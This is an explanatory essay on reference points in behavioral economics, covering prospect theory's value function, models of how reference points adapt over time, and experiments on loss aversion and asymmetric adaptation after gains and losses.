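# Reference-point adaptation and status quo bias in evaluating incremental change

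## Reference points: judging outcomes as gains and losses

People usually judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to something else, such as what they had before or what they expected, rather than by its absolute level. Psychologists and economists call the level they compare it with the reference point. A salary of $50,000 is a gain to someone who earned $40,000 last year and a loss to someone who earned $60,000.

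Reference points may help explain why people accept a series of changes one by one when they would have refused the total at the start. For example, a worker might turn down a job an hour farther from home but put up with six office moves that each add ten minutes to her commute. She may compare each new commute only with the one she had the week before. She is then using a moving baseline, which each step replaces, usually with the latest state. If she compared each new commute with the one she had when she took the job, she would be using a fixed baseline, and after the sixth move she would count an added hour. People could also accept a total change in an AI model that they would have refused at the start, if they compare each release only with the one before it.

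Whether a moving baseline has this effect depends partly on how people weigh a change against a reference point. Prospect theory is the usual account of how they do this.

### The value function

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the theory in 1979, in *Prospect theory*, as a rival to expected utility theory. In expected utility theory a person cares about final wealth and weighs each possible outcome by its probability. In prospect theory the person cares about gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a curve to this idea:

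v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

Here x is the distance of the outcome from the reference point, and v(x) is the value the person places on that outcome. The units of v are arbitrary, so only comparisons between values matter.

The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. The exponent of 0.88 expresses diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a dollar matters less the farther it lies from the reference point. The first $10 of a gain adds 7.6 to its value, while $10 on top of a $100 gain adds 5.0.

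Diminishing sensitivity complicates the simple account of gradual change. A step of a given size has the most weight when it starts from the reference point. If the reference point catches up after every step, each new step starts from there and gets full weight. A moving reference point can make people overlook the total change, but in this formula it doesn't reduce the weight of the next step.

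Both parameters are medians across 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student spent three one-hour sessions at a computer choosing between gambles and sure sums, for a flat fee regardless of their choices.

One pair of questions from the study shows how the reference point affects choices. The students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum, and set the sum that made the gambles equally attractive. The median was $112, so they required an extra $62 of possible gain to offset an extra $30 of possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman also posed the problem with $70 added to every fixed amount, which turned all the outcomes into gains. The $30 difference was now a smaller gain instead of a larger loss, and the students required only $29 more on the larger prize to offset it.

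### A stock bought at $30

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, give an example in which the reference point decides what a person does. An investor buys a stock at $30 and sees it drop to $20. She expects it to rise or fall by $5 with equal probability. Should she hold it or sell? The 1992 formula gives these values:

| Reference point | Sell at $20 | Price rises to $25 | Price falls to $15 | Average if she holds | Choice |
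|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | −17.07 | −9.27 | −24.39 | −16.83 | Hold |
| $20 | 0 | 4.12 | −9.27 | −2.58 | Sell |

An owner who still measures from $30 has lost $10 already. Because of diminishing sensitivity, a further $5 of loss would hurt her less than a $5 recovery would relieve her, so she takes the gamble. An owner who has adapted to $20 has lost nothing yet. She faces a possible gain of $5 and a possible loss of $5, and the loss weighs more, so she sells. (The table leaves out prospect theory's separate adjustment of probabilities, which changes neither choice.)

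With these parameters, the owner switches from holding to selling once her reference point falls below about $23.30, which is only roughly two-thirds of the way from the purchase price to the current price. Her preference for holding is also slight, since the two options differ by only 0.24 at a reference point of $30.

Only the decision to sell depends on loss aversion. The owner who measures from $30 sees every outcome as a loss, so the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 multiplies all her values equally, and she would hold whatever its size. The adapted owner sells only because the coefficient exceeds 1, and at exactly 1 she would be indifferent.

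### What can serve as a reference point

As Arkes and colleagues point out, Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1979 that the status quo, social norms and aspiration levels might all determine the reference point, but they gave no rule for how it changes over time. Other researchers have since proposed rules based on past outcomes or on expectations.

In *Reference dependence*, a chapter of online notes on behavioral economics, Collins gives examples of several possible reference points. The current state is a reasonable choice in many laboratory experiments but fits ordinary trade badly, since the owner of a bicycle shop presumably does not feel a loss at every sale. A past state can remain the reference point for a while, as when a lottery winner still compares this week's spending with last month's. People can also judge outcomes against their expectations, so an employee who expected a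 10% raise may take a 5% raise as a loss. To show that goals can be reference points, Collins uses a problem from Heath and colleagues (1999) in which two women each do 35 sit-ups before tiring. One had aimed for 31 and the other for 39, so the same performance is a success for one and a failure for the other. A social norm can also be a reference point, as when a worker compares her pay with the going rate.

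These candidate reference points often lead to different judgments of whether someone has gained or lost. Suppose an investor bought a stock at $30, saw it peak at $40 and expected it to be at $38 by today, but it now trades at $36. She is up $6 on the purchase price, down $4 on the peak and down $2 on her expectation. Measured from the current price, she has neither gained nor lost. If a theory lets the analyst choose the reference point after seeing how she behaves, it can fit almost anything she does, so the lack of a rule for choosing it beforehand matters a great deal.

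A shift in the reference point also differs from a change in belief about the facts, though observers may find the two hard to tell apart. Suppose residents protest the first night flight over their town but ignore the fifth. They may have come to regard some night flights as normal, or they may have found that they sleep through them. Asking them to compare the present with the quiet nights before the flights began would help to separate these explanations. Residents whose reference point has moved might object again, while those who have learned that they sleep through the flights would still not mind.

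Arkes and colleagues faced this problem in their own experiments, because an investor who has just seen a price rise may expect a further rise. They told subjects that stock prices are unpredictable, and in one design they used coin flips to set the price. Subjects had bought a share at $50. The experimenter's first flip moved it to $56 or $44, and a second would move it up or down by $4. Before the second flip, subjects named the lowest price at which they would sell. They all knew the odds, so differing beliefs about the stock should not have affected their answers. By the 1992 formula, when the share is at $44, an owner who measures from $50 should ask for at least $44.18, while one who has fully adapted to the new price should accept $43.07. This gap of only about a dollar comes entirely from the reference point.

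### How general is loss aversion?

Loss aversion is well known, but according to Eldad Yechiam, one of its critics, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper argued strongly for it without reporting any experiments to support it. Collins relays this criticism in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This result supports loss aversion, but the mean is lower than the 1992 estimate of 2.25. A narrower meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) found a mean of 1.31, and six of its 19 studies found significant loss aversion.

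Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, attribute the gap between the meta-analyses partly to the tasks that researchers use. One popular method presents a list of gambles with a fixed gain and increasing losses, most of them smaller than the gain. One such list pairs a $100 gain with losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that a participant who accepts or rejects these gambles at random would seem strongly loss averse, with an expected coefficient of 3.47.

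They tested the point by changing the list. With the original items, only 22.8% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, and the average loss-aversion coefficient was 1.46. When they spread the losses evenly around the $6 gain, from $4 to $8, and put the items in random order, 50.7% accepted the same bet and the average coefficient fell to 0.92, which means no loss aversion. Across five studies with 2,001 participants, loss aversion was absent for small amounts, barely visible at average losses of $40 (1.16) and clearer at $100 (1.54).

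These were hypothetical choices by online participants, but Brown and colleagues found that few features of study design substantially changed the estimates. Still, averaging many studies cannot remove a bias that many of them share. The evidence seems to support a coefficient near 1 for a few dollars and between 1.2 and 2 for amounts that people care about. If so, the adapted owner of a single $20 share might not mind the gamble, though the owner of several hundred shares probably would.

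David Gal and Derek Rucker reject loss aversion as a general principle in a 2018 article, which Collins (2019) describes in detail in *The case against loss aversion*. They accept that losses outweigh gains in some contexts, but they think inertia explains much of what others attribute to loss aversion. In one experiment, they gave people either a pen or a chocolate bar. When asked whether they wanted to exchange it, people tended to keep what they had. But when people had to actively choose between keeping their item and swapping it, about the same proportion chose the pen whichever item they had started with.

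Collins finds this result more convincing than Gal and Rucker's hypothetical questions about swapping identical coins and banknotes, where people might decline just to avoid a trivial effort. He notes that defenders of loss aversion could reply that the request for an active choice may have changed the reference point. His dislike of that kind of reply is reasonable, because nobody can check it without an independent measure of the reference point.

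Mellers et al. (2021) found that people were loss averse when their starting point was pleasant, but felt gains more strongly than losses when it was painful. The study asked people to rate how they would feel about their starting point and about a change for the better or worse. With an imagined salary of $60,000, a $10,000 cut lowered the average rating by 3.88 points and a $10,000 raise lifted it by 1.56. With a salary of $20,000, the cut lowered the rating by 1.49 points and the raise lifted it by 4.55. The pattern also appeared when the reference point was an expected exam grade or an exercise goal.

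Mellers and her coauthors explain this by keeping the value curve centered on the status quo and letting the reference point fall elsewhere on it. In the 1992 formula, the curve moves with the reference point, so the steeper side is always the loss side. The ratings don't settle which account is right, because the results depended on the question asked. When the researchers asked other participants which change would cause stronger emotions, 63% picked the loss even from a salary of $20,000.

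### Where the dispute matters

Some arguments about gradual change do not depend on loss aversion. A reference point can move whether or not losses weigh more than gains. The loss-aversion coefficient also does not determine whether several small losses hurt more than one large one, since it multiplies both sides of the comparison. The answer depends instead on diminishing sensitivity, which is somewhat better supported than loss aversion. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) gathered 812 estimates from 166 papers and found average patterns consistent with diminishing sensitivity, although the results varied with how researchers measured it.

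Loss aversion matters more for expectations because it makes a disappointment weigh more than an equally large pleasant surprise. It is also a common explanation of status quo bias, the preference for an option because it is the current state or the previous choice. If Gal and Rucker are right, status quo bias is real but has another cause, and it should weaken whenever people have to make an active choice.

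The size of the coefficient matters most for a change that brings both a gain and a loss. Suppose a step brings a gain of 10 units and a loss of 6, and a person values them separately and adds the results. With the exponent of 0.88, she accepts the step if her coefficient is below about 1.57. She would accept it at Walasek and colleagues' average but refuse it at Brown and colleagues' average. If her reference point then catches up fully, she will judge the next identical step the same way. She will also reach the same verdict on ten such steps taken together, because multiplying the gain and the loss by ten multiplies both values by the same factor. So for steps of this kind, the value function alone cannot explain why someone would accept each step but refuse the total.

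## How a reference point moves with experience

The psychologist Harry Helson studied how reference points in perception move decades before prospect theory. He proposed that people judge a weight, a light or a temperature against an adaptation level, the level that currently feels neutral to them. A room at 18°C feels warm to someone who has just come in from the snow and cool to someone who has just left a sauna, because their adaptation levels differ.

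Helson treated the adaptation level as a weighted average of the stimulus being judged, its background and past stimuli. He averaged logarithms, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts as the same change as a rise from 20 to 40. In *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) list several later models that also treat the reference point as a weighted average of past stimuli. They complain that researchers using such models rarely justify their choice of reference point or explain exactly how it changes.

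When change is gradual, people may stop noticing how far things have moved if old states lose their weight in the reference point as new ones arrive. They should still notice the total change if the starting state keeps some of its weight.

### A simple updating rule

The simplest rule for a moving reference point is:

R(t + 1) = R(t) + a[x(t) − R(t)]

Here x(t) is the outcome in period t, R(t) is the reference point in that period, and a is the adaptation rate, the share of the gap between the outcome and the reference point that closes in one period. If a is 0, the reference point never moves and the person uses a fixed baseline. If a is 1, it moves all the way to the latest outcome and she uses a moving baseline. The rule is recursive, so she needs only her old reference point and the latest outcome to work out the new one.

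Suppose a worker's daily pay rises from $100 to $110 and stays there. With an adaptation rate of 0.5 per month, she feels $10 ahead at first, $5 ahead a month later and $2.50 ahead the month after that. With a rate of 0.1, she takes about 22 months to feel only $1 ahead.

Now suppose the outcome starts at the reference point and then rises by the same amount, s, in every period. Let g(t) be the felt gap, x(t) − R(t), just after a new step arrives. Before the next step, adaptation removes a share a of this gap, and then the step adds s:

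g(t + 1) = (1 − a)g(t) + s

The gap stops growing when adaptation removes as much as each step adds. At that point ag = s, so the gap is s/a. Starting from zero, the gap after n steps is (s/a)[1 − (1 − a)^n], which approaches s/a as n grows.

With steps of 10 and an adaptation rate of 0.5, the gap between the current level and the reference point is 10 after the first step, then 15, 17.5 and 18.75. By the tenth step the gap is almost exactly 20, while the total change is 100. After a hundred steps the gap is still 20 and the total change is 1,000, so the person feels only 2% of the total change.

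Under this rule, the felt gap depends on the recent pace of change. At a rate of 0.5, it includes all of the latest step, half of the one before, a quarter of the one before that, and so on. If the steps shrink from 10 to 5, the gap falls from 20 to 15, then to 12.5, and eventually approaches 10. The person would feel less far ahead after each step, even though the total was still rising.

If an outcome grows by 10% each period, the steps keep getting larger, and so does the gap between the outcome and a person's reference point. But if she adapts to ratios, as in Helson's theory, with an adaptation rate of 0.5, the outcome will always be about 21% above her reference point.

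People still notice each new step, as they do when the reference point catches up fully. Once the gap in the example has settled into a steady pattern, each step raises it from 10 to 20, and adaptation then brings it back to 10.

Other rules also produce a gap that levels off. Someone who compares the present with the average of the five latest states, including the current one, also ends up with a gap of 20 when each step is 10. With any reference point that follows the outcome at a constant distance, the gap doesn't show how much change has accumulated.

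### An experiment with 63 price paths

Baucells, Weber and Welfens tried to measure people's reference points directly to see whether they follow such a rule. They showed 55 students at the University of Mannheim 63 graphs of a stock price, each with three to ten prices. The students were to imagine that they had bought the stock at the first price and then gone on vacation, where they could watch the price but not trade. For each graph, they clicked on the selling price at which they would feel "neither happy nor unhappy" the next day.

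The wording of this question mattered. In a pretest, the researchers had asked students for a price that was neither a gain nor a loss, and the students focused almost entirely on the purchase price. They seem to have understood "gain" and "loss" in the accounting sense. Measured that way, their reference points would hardly have moved.

The researchers designed pairs of graphs that differed in only one respect. For example, one price path ran €250, €200, €150, €200 and another ran €150, €200, €250, €200. Both have the same current price, highest price, lowest price and average, but the purchase price is €100 higher in the first. The students' average reference price was €235.04 for the first path and €182.22 for the second, a difference of about half the difference in purchase price.

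Across all the paths, the purchase price carried about 50% of the weight, the current price about 30%, and the prices in between shared the remaining 20%. The highest price had little separate influence, and the lowest had almost none. This conflicts with an experiment by Uri Gneezy (2005), which Baucells and colleagues describe. Gneezy found that people were more willing to sell when the price reached its historical peak, and concluded that the peak was a better candidate for the reference point than the initial price. The two views have different implications for a series of gains. When a price keeps rising, the latest price is always the peak, so a person who measures from the peak has adapted fully after every step.

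The updating rule predicts that recent prices matter more than older ones. To test this, the researchers used pairs of paths that contained the same prices in a different order, such as €200, €250, €200, €200, €200 and €200, €200, €200, €250, €200. If recent prices mattered more, the second path should have produced a higher reference price. Only one of five such pairs showed a significant difference, and it was in the opposite direction to the prediction. Yet the students believed that recent prices had influenced them more.

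The next table shows how much the estimates differ from the updating rule. The estimates come from paths of six to ten prices, and the table applies them to a path of eight. The table uses an adaptation rate of 0.34 for the updating rule, so that the rule's weight on the last price matches the estimate.

| Price | Weight under the updating rule | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| First (purchase) | 5% | 47% |
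| Second | 3% | 4% |
| Third to sixth, together | 35% | 8% |
| Seventh | 22% | 6% |
| Eighth (current) | 34% | 34% |

No other adaptation rate would fit much better. A low rate would leave more weight on the purchase price but less on the current price.

Baucells and colleagues fitted a formula to these weights and worked through an example. An investor buys a stock at €100, which becomes her reference price. The price drops to €90, and her reference price falls to €96.23, with 62.33% of the weight on the purchase price and 37.67% on the new one. Then the price rises to €110. The purchase price now has a weight of 57.42%, the €90 price only 9.14%, and the current price 33.44%, so her reference price is €102.43.

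When the third price arrived, the €90 price lost three-quarters of its weight, but the weight of the purchase price barely changed. Under a recursive rule, both weights would shrink by the same proportion, since the investor would remember only the blend of the two prices. *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, the three researchers' 2011 article, reports the same general pattern, in which the first and last prices have the most weight and the prices in between have smaller weights that do not decay. It concludes that reference prices are not recursive.

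### When the rules disagree

The two accounts differ considerably for a series of equal steps. Suppose a series starts at 0 and rises by 10 ten times, reaching 100. A person who gives equal weight to the first and last states has a reference point of 50, so she feels a gap of 50. The gap keeps growing by 5 with every step, reaching 100 after another ten steps.

The weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give an even larger gap. The states in between average 50, so the reference point after ten steps is 40 and the gap is 60. The fitted formula gives almost the same gap, 61.

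| Steps of 10 | Total change | Gap under updating, a = 0.5 | Gap under updating, a = 0.1 | Gap with equal weights on first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 50 | 19.4 | 41.0 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 20.0 | 65.1 | 50 |
| 20 | 200 | 20.0 | 87.8 | 100 |
| 50 | 500 | 20.0 | 99.5 | 250 |

(The updating columns show the gap before the reference point has responded to the latest step. The last column already includes that response. At a rate of 0.5, the strictly comparable gap would settle at 10.)

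After ten steps, a slow adapter with an adaptation rate of a = 0.1 is still more aware of the total change than someone who uses the first and last states. The gap between her reference point and the current state levels off only later. A short series therefore can't show whether a person is adapting slowly or permanently giving some weight to the starting state. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to follow her for many more than 1/a steps, or vary the order of past states as Baucells and colleagues did.

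Even a small permanent weight on the starting state matters in the long run. Suppose a person's reference point puts 10% of its weight on the starting state, and the other 90% follows the updating rule at a rate of 0.5. After ten steps of 10, the gap she feels between the current state and her reference point is 28, not much more than the 20 she would feel if the starting state had no permanent weight. After a hundred steps, it is 118. Accumulated change therefore goes completely unnoticed only if the starting state loses all its weight.

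It's hard to say how often that happens. The students in Mannheim could always see the purchase price on the graph, so they did not need to remember it. They had also supposedly chosen to buy at that price, which gave them a reason to care about it. A resident whose town grows noisier over twenty years has no graph or purchase price. She may gradually forget the original noise level, and then the updating rule might describe her better than it describes the students.

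The experiment's 63 paths also never rose more than three times in a row, so the gap of 60 after ten rises is an extrapolation. The students received a flat fee of €8 for saying how they would feel, and they might feel or act differently if they owned the stock.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) describe the evidence on how reference points form as scarce and mixed. They count the 2011 article among the findings that do not fit expectation-based reference points. This seems fair, at least for the 2007 version of the experiment. Students in that version were told to treat every daily change between −€50 and +€50 as equally likely, so they should have expected the price to stay at its current level, yet the purchase price had more influence.

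### Adaptation at work and in unemployment

Field studies have the advantage that people live through the changes instead of viewing them on a screen. Adaptation in these studies takes anywhere from hours to months.

In *Reference-Dependent Job Search* (2017), Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues studied a 2005 change to unemployment benefits in Hungary. Benefits had previously fallen in one step and now fell in two, but their overall generosity stayed about the same. People left unemployment at a higher rate shortly before a cut and especially after it, and then the rate declined again. This fits a model in which job seekers compare their income with their recent income, so they search hard just after a cut and ease off as they get used to having less.

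The rate could also decline because the people who find work most easily leave first. DellaVigna and colleagues allowed for such differences among job seekers, and their model still fitted the data better than most versions of the standard model. They estimate that the reference point adjusts slowly, over months.

Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found much faster adjustment among New York taxi drivers in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021). Drivers were more likely to end a shift when they had earned more that day, and recent fares had a stronger effect than earlier ones. Thakral and Tô explain this with a reference point that adjusts to unexpected earnings after a lag, so a driver who has an unusually good first hour has partly got used to the extra money by the afternoon.

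These studies do not test a long series of equal steps, so they can't show whether the starting state eventually loses all its weight. They do show that an adaptation rate means little without a unit of time. Suppose half of any gap closes in two months. If steps of 10 arrive every month, only 29% of the gap closes between them and it builds up to about 34, so a person would feel several steps at once. If the steps arrive once a year, more than 98% of the gap closes in between and it reaches barely more than 10, so the same person would feel only the latest step.

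### Three rounds of pay

Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Count Your Losses, and Cut Your Blessings*, looked for adaptation over a much shorter period. They recruited workers in Great Britain through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. About 1,500 of them did the tedious task of finding copies of an emoji in a grid.

Before the task, each worker stated how much she would like to earn in five minutes. She then worked through three sequences of grids in random order. In one, the pay per grid matched her stated figure. Of the other two, one paid more and one paid less, by the same percentage, between 5% and 20%. The grids grew larger as she went on, so her pay per minute fell, and she could quit a sequence whenever she liked. The researchers measured how long she stayed. On average, the three sequences together took about half an hour.

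One of their results suggests that the first sequence had a lasting influence. In the third sequence, workers spent 1.51% less time for each 1% that pay was below its level in the first sequence, but only 0.75% more time for each 1% that it was above. A loss-averse worker would behave this way if she still compared her pay with her first rate.

But the result is fragile. When Adamo and Cantarella analyzed the change in each worker's time between the first and third sequences, the figures were 1.54% and 1.05%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.237). Comparisons between consecutive sequences also showed no clear difference between losses and gains.

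Adamo and Cantarella also compared two possible reference points, the pay each worker had said she wanted and the pay in the previous sequence. When both were included in the same analysis, a 1% deviation from the stated figure changed the time spent by 1.45%, while a 1% deviation from the previous sequence's pay changed it by only 0.03%. They conclude that the workers kept the expectation they had stated beforehand as their reference point and did not update it to the pay they had received. In the updating rule, this means the workers' adaptation rate over half an hour was close to zero.

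The evidence that workers did not update their reference point is stronger than the evidence that they judged pay against their stated expectation. In another version of the analysis, only the pay in the current sequence mattered. The result would be the same if workers had no reference point and worked longer for better pay.

### What makes adaptation fast or slow

Taxi drivers seem to adapt within a shift, while the Prolific workers did not adapt within half an hour. This may be partly because the workers' pay moved up and down at random, so they had little reason to treat any one rate as the new normal. According to Adamo and Cantarella's summary of Andersen et al. (2025), open-air market vendors first responded to unexpected changes in income as a departure from their reference point, but adapted quickly once the changes persisted. So a lasting change probably moves the reference point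 faster than one that might soon reverse.

Adaptation may also be slower when the original state stays in view. An investor's brokerage website probably shows her what she paid for a stock every time she logs in. Few people have a comparable record of how long their commute took five years ago. Baucells and colleagues suggest that the purchase price matters partly because it is the first price in the series and partly because the investor made a decision at that price. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because every price path began with the purchase. If the decision is what matters, people may adapt faster to changes they didn't choose.

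The number of intervening states has a smaller effect. In Baucells and colleagues' formula, the weight on the purchase price falls from 62% with two prices to 57% with three, and would be about 45% with eleven. The direction of the change may also matter, since some experiments find that the reference point shifts more after gains than after losses.

Individuals differ widely in how they weight prices. Baucells and colleagues sorted their 55 students into three groups by the weights they used. One group of 16 gave the purchase price an average weight of 80% and the current price 8%. Another 31 were close to the overall average. The remaining 8 gave the purchase price 14% and the current price 67%.

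These differences would strongly affect how people see the same series. After ten steps of 10, the students who held on to the purchase price would feel a gap of 86, those in the middle group 57, and those who followed the current price about 24. The last figure is close to the 20 that the updating rule gives at a rate of 0.5, so over ten steps these 8 students would look like people whose reference point no longer depended on the starting price. But after twenty steps their gap would be 47 if they kept the same weights, while the updating rule would still give 20.

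## Larger shifts after gains than after losses

The updating rule in the last section uses the same adaptation rate for outcomes above and below the reference point. If people adapt more to gains than to losses, they will get used to the benefits of a gradual change before its drawbacks, and so will overlook a series of improvements more easily than a series of setbacks.

The main evidence for such a difference comes from the stock experiments of Arkes and colleagues, which appeared in a journal in 2008.

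### A $30 stock that rises or falls by $6

Arkes and colleagues first surveyed students in an introductory finance course at Ohio State University. One group of 138 imagined that they had bought a stock at $30 and learned last month that it had risen to $36. They named the price that would make them just as happy this month as that news had, and their answers averaged $40.24. Another 141 imagined that the stock had dropped to $24 and named the price that would make them just as sad again. Their answers averaged $21.49.

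To infer a shift in the reference point from these answers, the researchers assumed that the value function keeps its shape. Two gains then feel equally good only if they lie equally far from the reference point, and the same goes for two losses:

P* − R* = P1 − R0, so R* − R0 = P* − P1

Here R0 is the old reference point, P1 is last month's price, R* is the new reference point and P* is the price the student names. After the gain, the reference point rose by $40.24 − $36 = $4.24, or 71% of the price change. After the loss, it fell by $24 − $21.49 = $2.51, or 42%. A student who had not adapted would have answered $36 after the gain and $24 after the loss, and one who had adapted fully would have answered $42 and $18.

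On average, $1.76 of the $6 gain still felt like a gain, while $3.49 of the $6 loss still felt like a loss.

In another version, the owner sold the stock at $36 or $24 and later bought it back at the same price. The researchers expected the sale to close a mental account, the economist Richard Thaler's term for a set of gains and losses that a person evaluates together. The average shift did increase, from $3.37 to $4.52. It was $5.84 after a gain, almost the whole $6, but only $3.07 after a loss. About half of the old loss still counted, even though the owner had since paid $24 for the stock. This version also lasts a month longer, which may explain some of the extra adaptation.

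### Selling prices with money at stake

Participants earned nothing for careful answers on the questionnaire, so Arkes and colleagues also ran a trading game with 100 students. As in the coin-flip problem described earlier, students named their lowest selling price before a coin flip moved the stock up or down by $4. This time the stock had cost $20 and was now worth $26 or $14.

The experimenter drew a random offer between the two possible final prices. If the offer was at least as high as the student's minimum, she sold at the offered price. Otherwise, she kept the stock until the flip. Her best strategy is to name what the stock is worth to her, because if she names less, she may have to sell for too little, and if she names more, she may miss an offer she would have liked. Students went home with between $15 and $25, depending on how their trades turned out.

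The researchers then looked for the reference point R that would make the student indifferent between her minimum price P and the gamble:

v(P − R) = 0.5v(H − R) + 0.5v(L − R)

The reference point shifted by an average of $5.93 after a gain and $5.34 after a loss. This $0.59 gap was only a third of the $1.73 gap in the questionnaire, but it was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Selling and repurchasing the stock after a delay of 10 to 25 minutes increased the average shift by $0.39.

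In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation*, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2008) repeated both experiments with students in China, Korea and the United States. They combined the Chinese and Korean students into one group because they found no significant difference between the two nationalities. In the new questionnaire, each student answered both the gain and the loss question. The next table gives the results of the two studies.

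| Experiment | Shift after a $6 gain | Shift after a $6 loss |
|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire | $4.24 | $2.51 |
| Same, stock in a portfolio of two | $3.82 | $1.55 |
| Same, with sale and repurchase | $5.84 | $3.07 |
| First paid game | $5.75 | $5.13 |
| Same, with sale and repurchase | $6.10 | $5.55 |
| Second questionnaire, Asia | $6.15 | $4.21 |
| Second questionnaire, US | $3.63 | $2.56 |
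| Second paid game, Asia | $6.65 | $5.54 |
| Same, with sale and repurchase | $6.41 | $5.10 |
| Second paid game, US | $6.62 | $4.92 |
| Same, with sale and repurchase | $6.77 | $5.06 |

(The study converted Korean prices to dollars and treated Chinese prices in yuan as if they were dollars. The figures of $5.93 and $5.34 for the first paid game average its two rows.)

The shift is larger after a gain in every row. Selling and repurchasing had a less consistent effect, slightly increasing adaptation among the Americans and reducing it among the Asian students. Arkes and colleagues suggest that the sale drew attention to the price change, and that the Asian students then expected the change to reverse. They cite earlier research in which Chinese students predicted reversals more often than Americans did. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known, and the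 students knew that a coin toss would decide the next price.

### Why gains might move the reference point further

Arkes and colleagues think that people adjust their reference points partly to feel better. They build on Thaler's view that people prefer to count gains separately and losses together. When an owner moves her reference point up after a gain, she closes a mental account on part of that gain, which she enjoys. A further gain then starts from the new reference point, where it feels largest. Closing the account after a loss would hurt, and a further loss would hurt more if it started from a new reference point than if she added it to the old loss. So she keeps the losses in one open account.

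The paid game shows how this might work. Suppose the owner adds the value of whatever she has banked to the average value of the two final prices, measured from her new reference point. The 1992 formula gives these totals:

| How far the reference point moves from $20 | Total value after the gain | Total value after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.71 | −10.60 |
| By $2 | 4.96 | −11.15 |
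| By the full $6 | 2.72 | −13.01 |

She does best by moving her reference point up by $2 after a gain and leaving it unchanged after a loss. This matches the direction of the asymmetry but not the size of the shifts, since the students in the paid game apparently moved their reference points by more than $5 after both gains and losses. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge the difference and suggest that a sense of reality also pulls people toward the current price. If so, that sense of reality accounts for most of the shift. Full adaptation after a gain also leaves her worse off in this calculation, so the wish to feel better can't explain why shifts after gains came so close to $6.

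According to the cross-cultural study, a person who is less loss averse should adapt more to both gains and losses, because closing a losing account hurts her less and she has less to fear from giving up the cushion of an earlier gain. The Asian students were less loss averse, with an average coefficient of 1.55 for a $25 loss, compared with 1.89 for the Americans, though the two groups may also have differed in many other ways.

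Differences in attention may also explain the asymmetry. In *Reference Price Adjustments for Winners and Losers*, LeCompte summarizes four laboratory experiments by Susan Grant, Ying Xie and Dilip Soman, each with 60 to 95 students. They also found that participants updated their reference prices more for winning stocks. They argue that a gain makes investors think about taking a profit, so they follow the price actively, while a loss makes them wait to break even, so they keep the purchase price as their reference point. Participants also remembered the price history of winning stocks more accurately.

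Arkes and colleagues connect their finding to the hedonic treadmill, the idea that people soon get used to improvements and want more. They trace this idea to 1978 work by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman. A worker who gets a raise soon sees her new salary as normal and starts working toward the next raise. If people adapt less to losses, a pay cut of the same size should bother her for longer than the raise pleased her.

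### Problems with the measurements

The questionnaire result depends heavily on whether investors judge price changes in dollars or percentages. Arkes and colleagues assumed that changes feel the same when they are equal in dollars, but investors may think in percentages, as in Helson's theory of adaptation. The rise from $30 to $36 is a gain of 20%. If $40.24 feels just as good because it is also 20% above the reference point, the new reference point is $33.53. By the same reasoning, $21.49 is 20% below a reference point of $26.86.

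The shifts are then $3.53 after the gain and $3.14 after the loss, so most of the asymmetry disappears. In the second questionnaire, the asymmetry reverses slightly, with shifts of about $5.1 after the gain and $5.3 after the loss in Asia, and $3.0 and $3.2 in the United States. In the first study, the researchers say that their conclusion is the same in percentages, but they made that comparison by dividing the dollar shifts in the paid game by the purchase price. They did not allow for the possibility that the students judged gains and losses in percentages.

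The wording may also have mattered. The first questionnaire described the owner as "delighted" by the gain but only "disappointed" by the loss. Delight is probably the stronger feeling, so students might have needed a larger second change to match it.

People also tend to underestimate how quickly they will cope with a loss, as Lee, Kräussl and colleagues (2010) point out in *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?* The students answering the loss question may therefore have adapted less in imagination than they would have in practice. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, note that ratings of pleasure and pain give mixed results on loss aversion, perhaps because the reference point is not emotionally neutral. If the reference point feels pleasant after a gain and unpleasant after a loss, a price can feel the same as last month's but lie at a different distance from the reference point.

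The paid games avoid questions about feelings, but inferring reference points from them requires an exact value function. With the usual exponent of 0.88, no reference point could explain some of the prices that students named. Arkes and colleagues therefore used 0.2, which implies that a $10 gain feels only about 1.6 times as good as a $1 gain. In the cross-cultural study, they estimated exponents of 0.97 for similar students in Asia and 0.84 for those in the United States. With these exponents, they could solve for a reference point in only 20% to 30% of the answers, so they used 0.5 instead. The value function that fitted the students' other choices apparently could not account for most of their selling prices.

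A low exponent makes the equation solvable, but the solution is hard to interpret. If a student ignores her purchase price and asks for the average final price, $26 after the gain or $14 after the loss, the method with an exponent of 0.2 treats her as almost fully adapted. A student who still measures from $20 should ask for $24.77 after the gain, but so should a student whose reference point has moved to about $24.77. Her answer is therefore consistent with either no adaptation or adaptation of nearly $5.

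Baucells and colleagues objected to this procedure for a similar reason. They thought it encourages people to reason about the right price instead of reporting an intuitive reference point. The instructions did explain at length why students should name their true valuation, and the students were studying finance.

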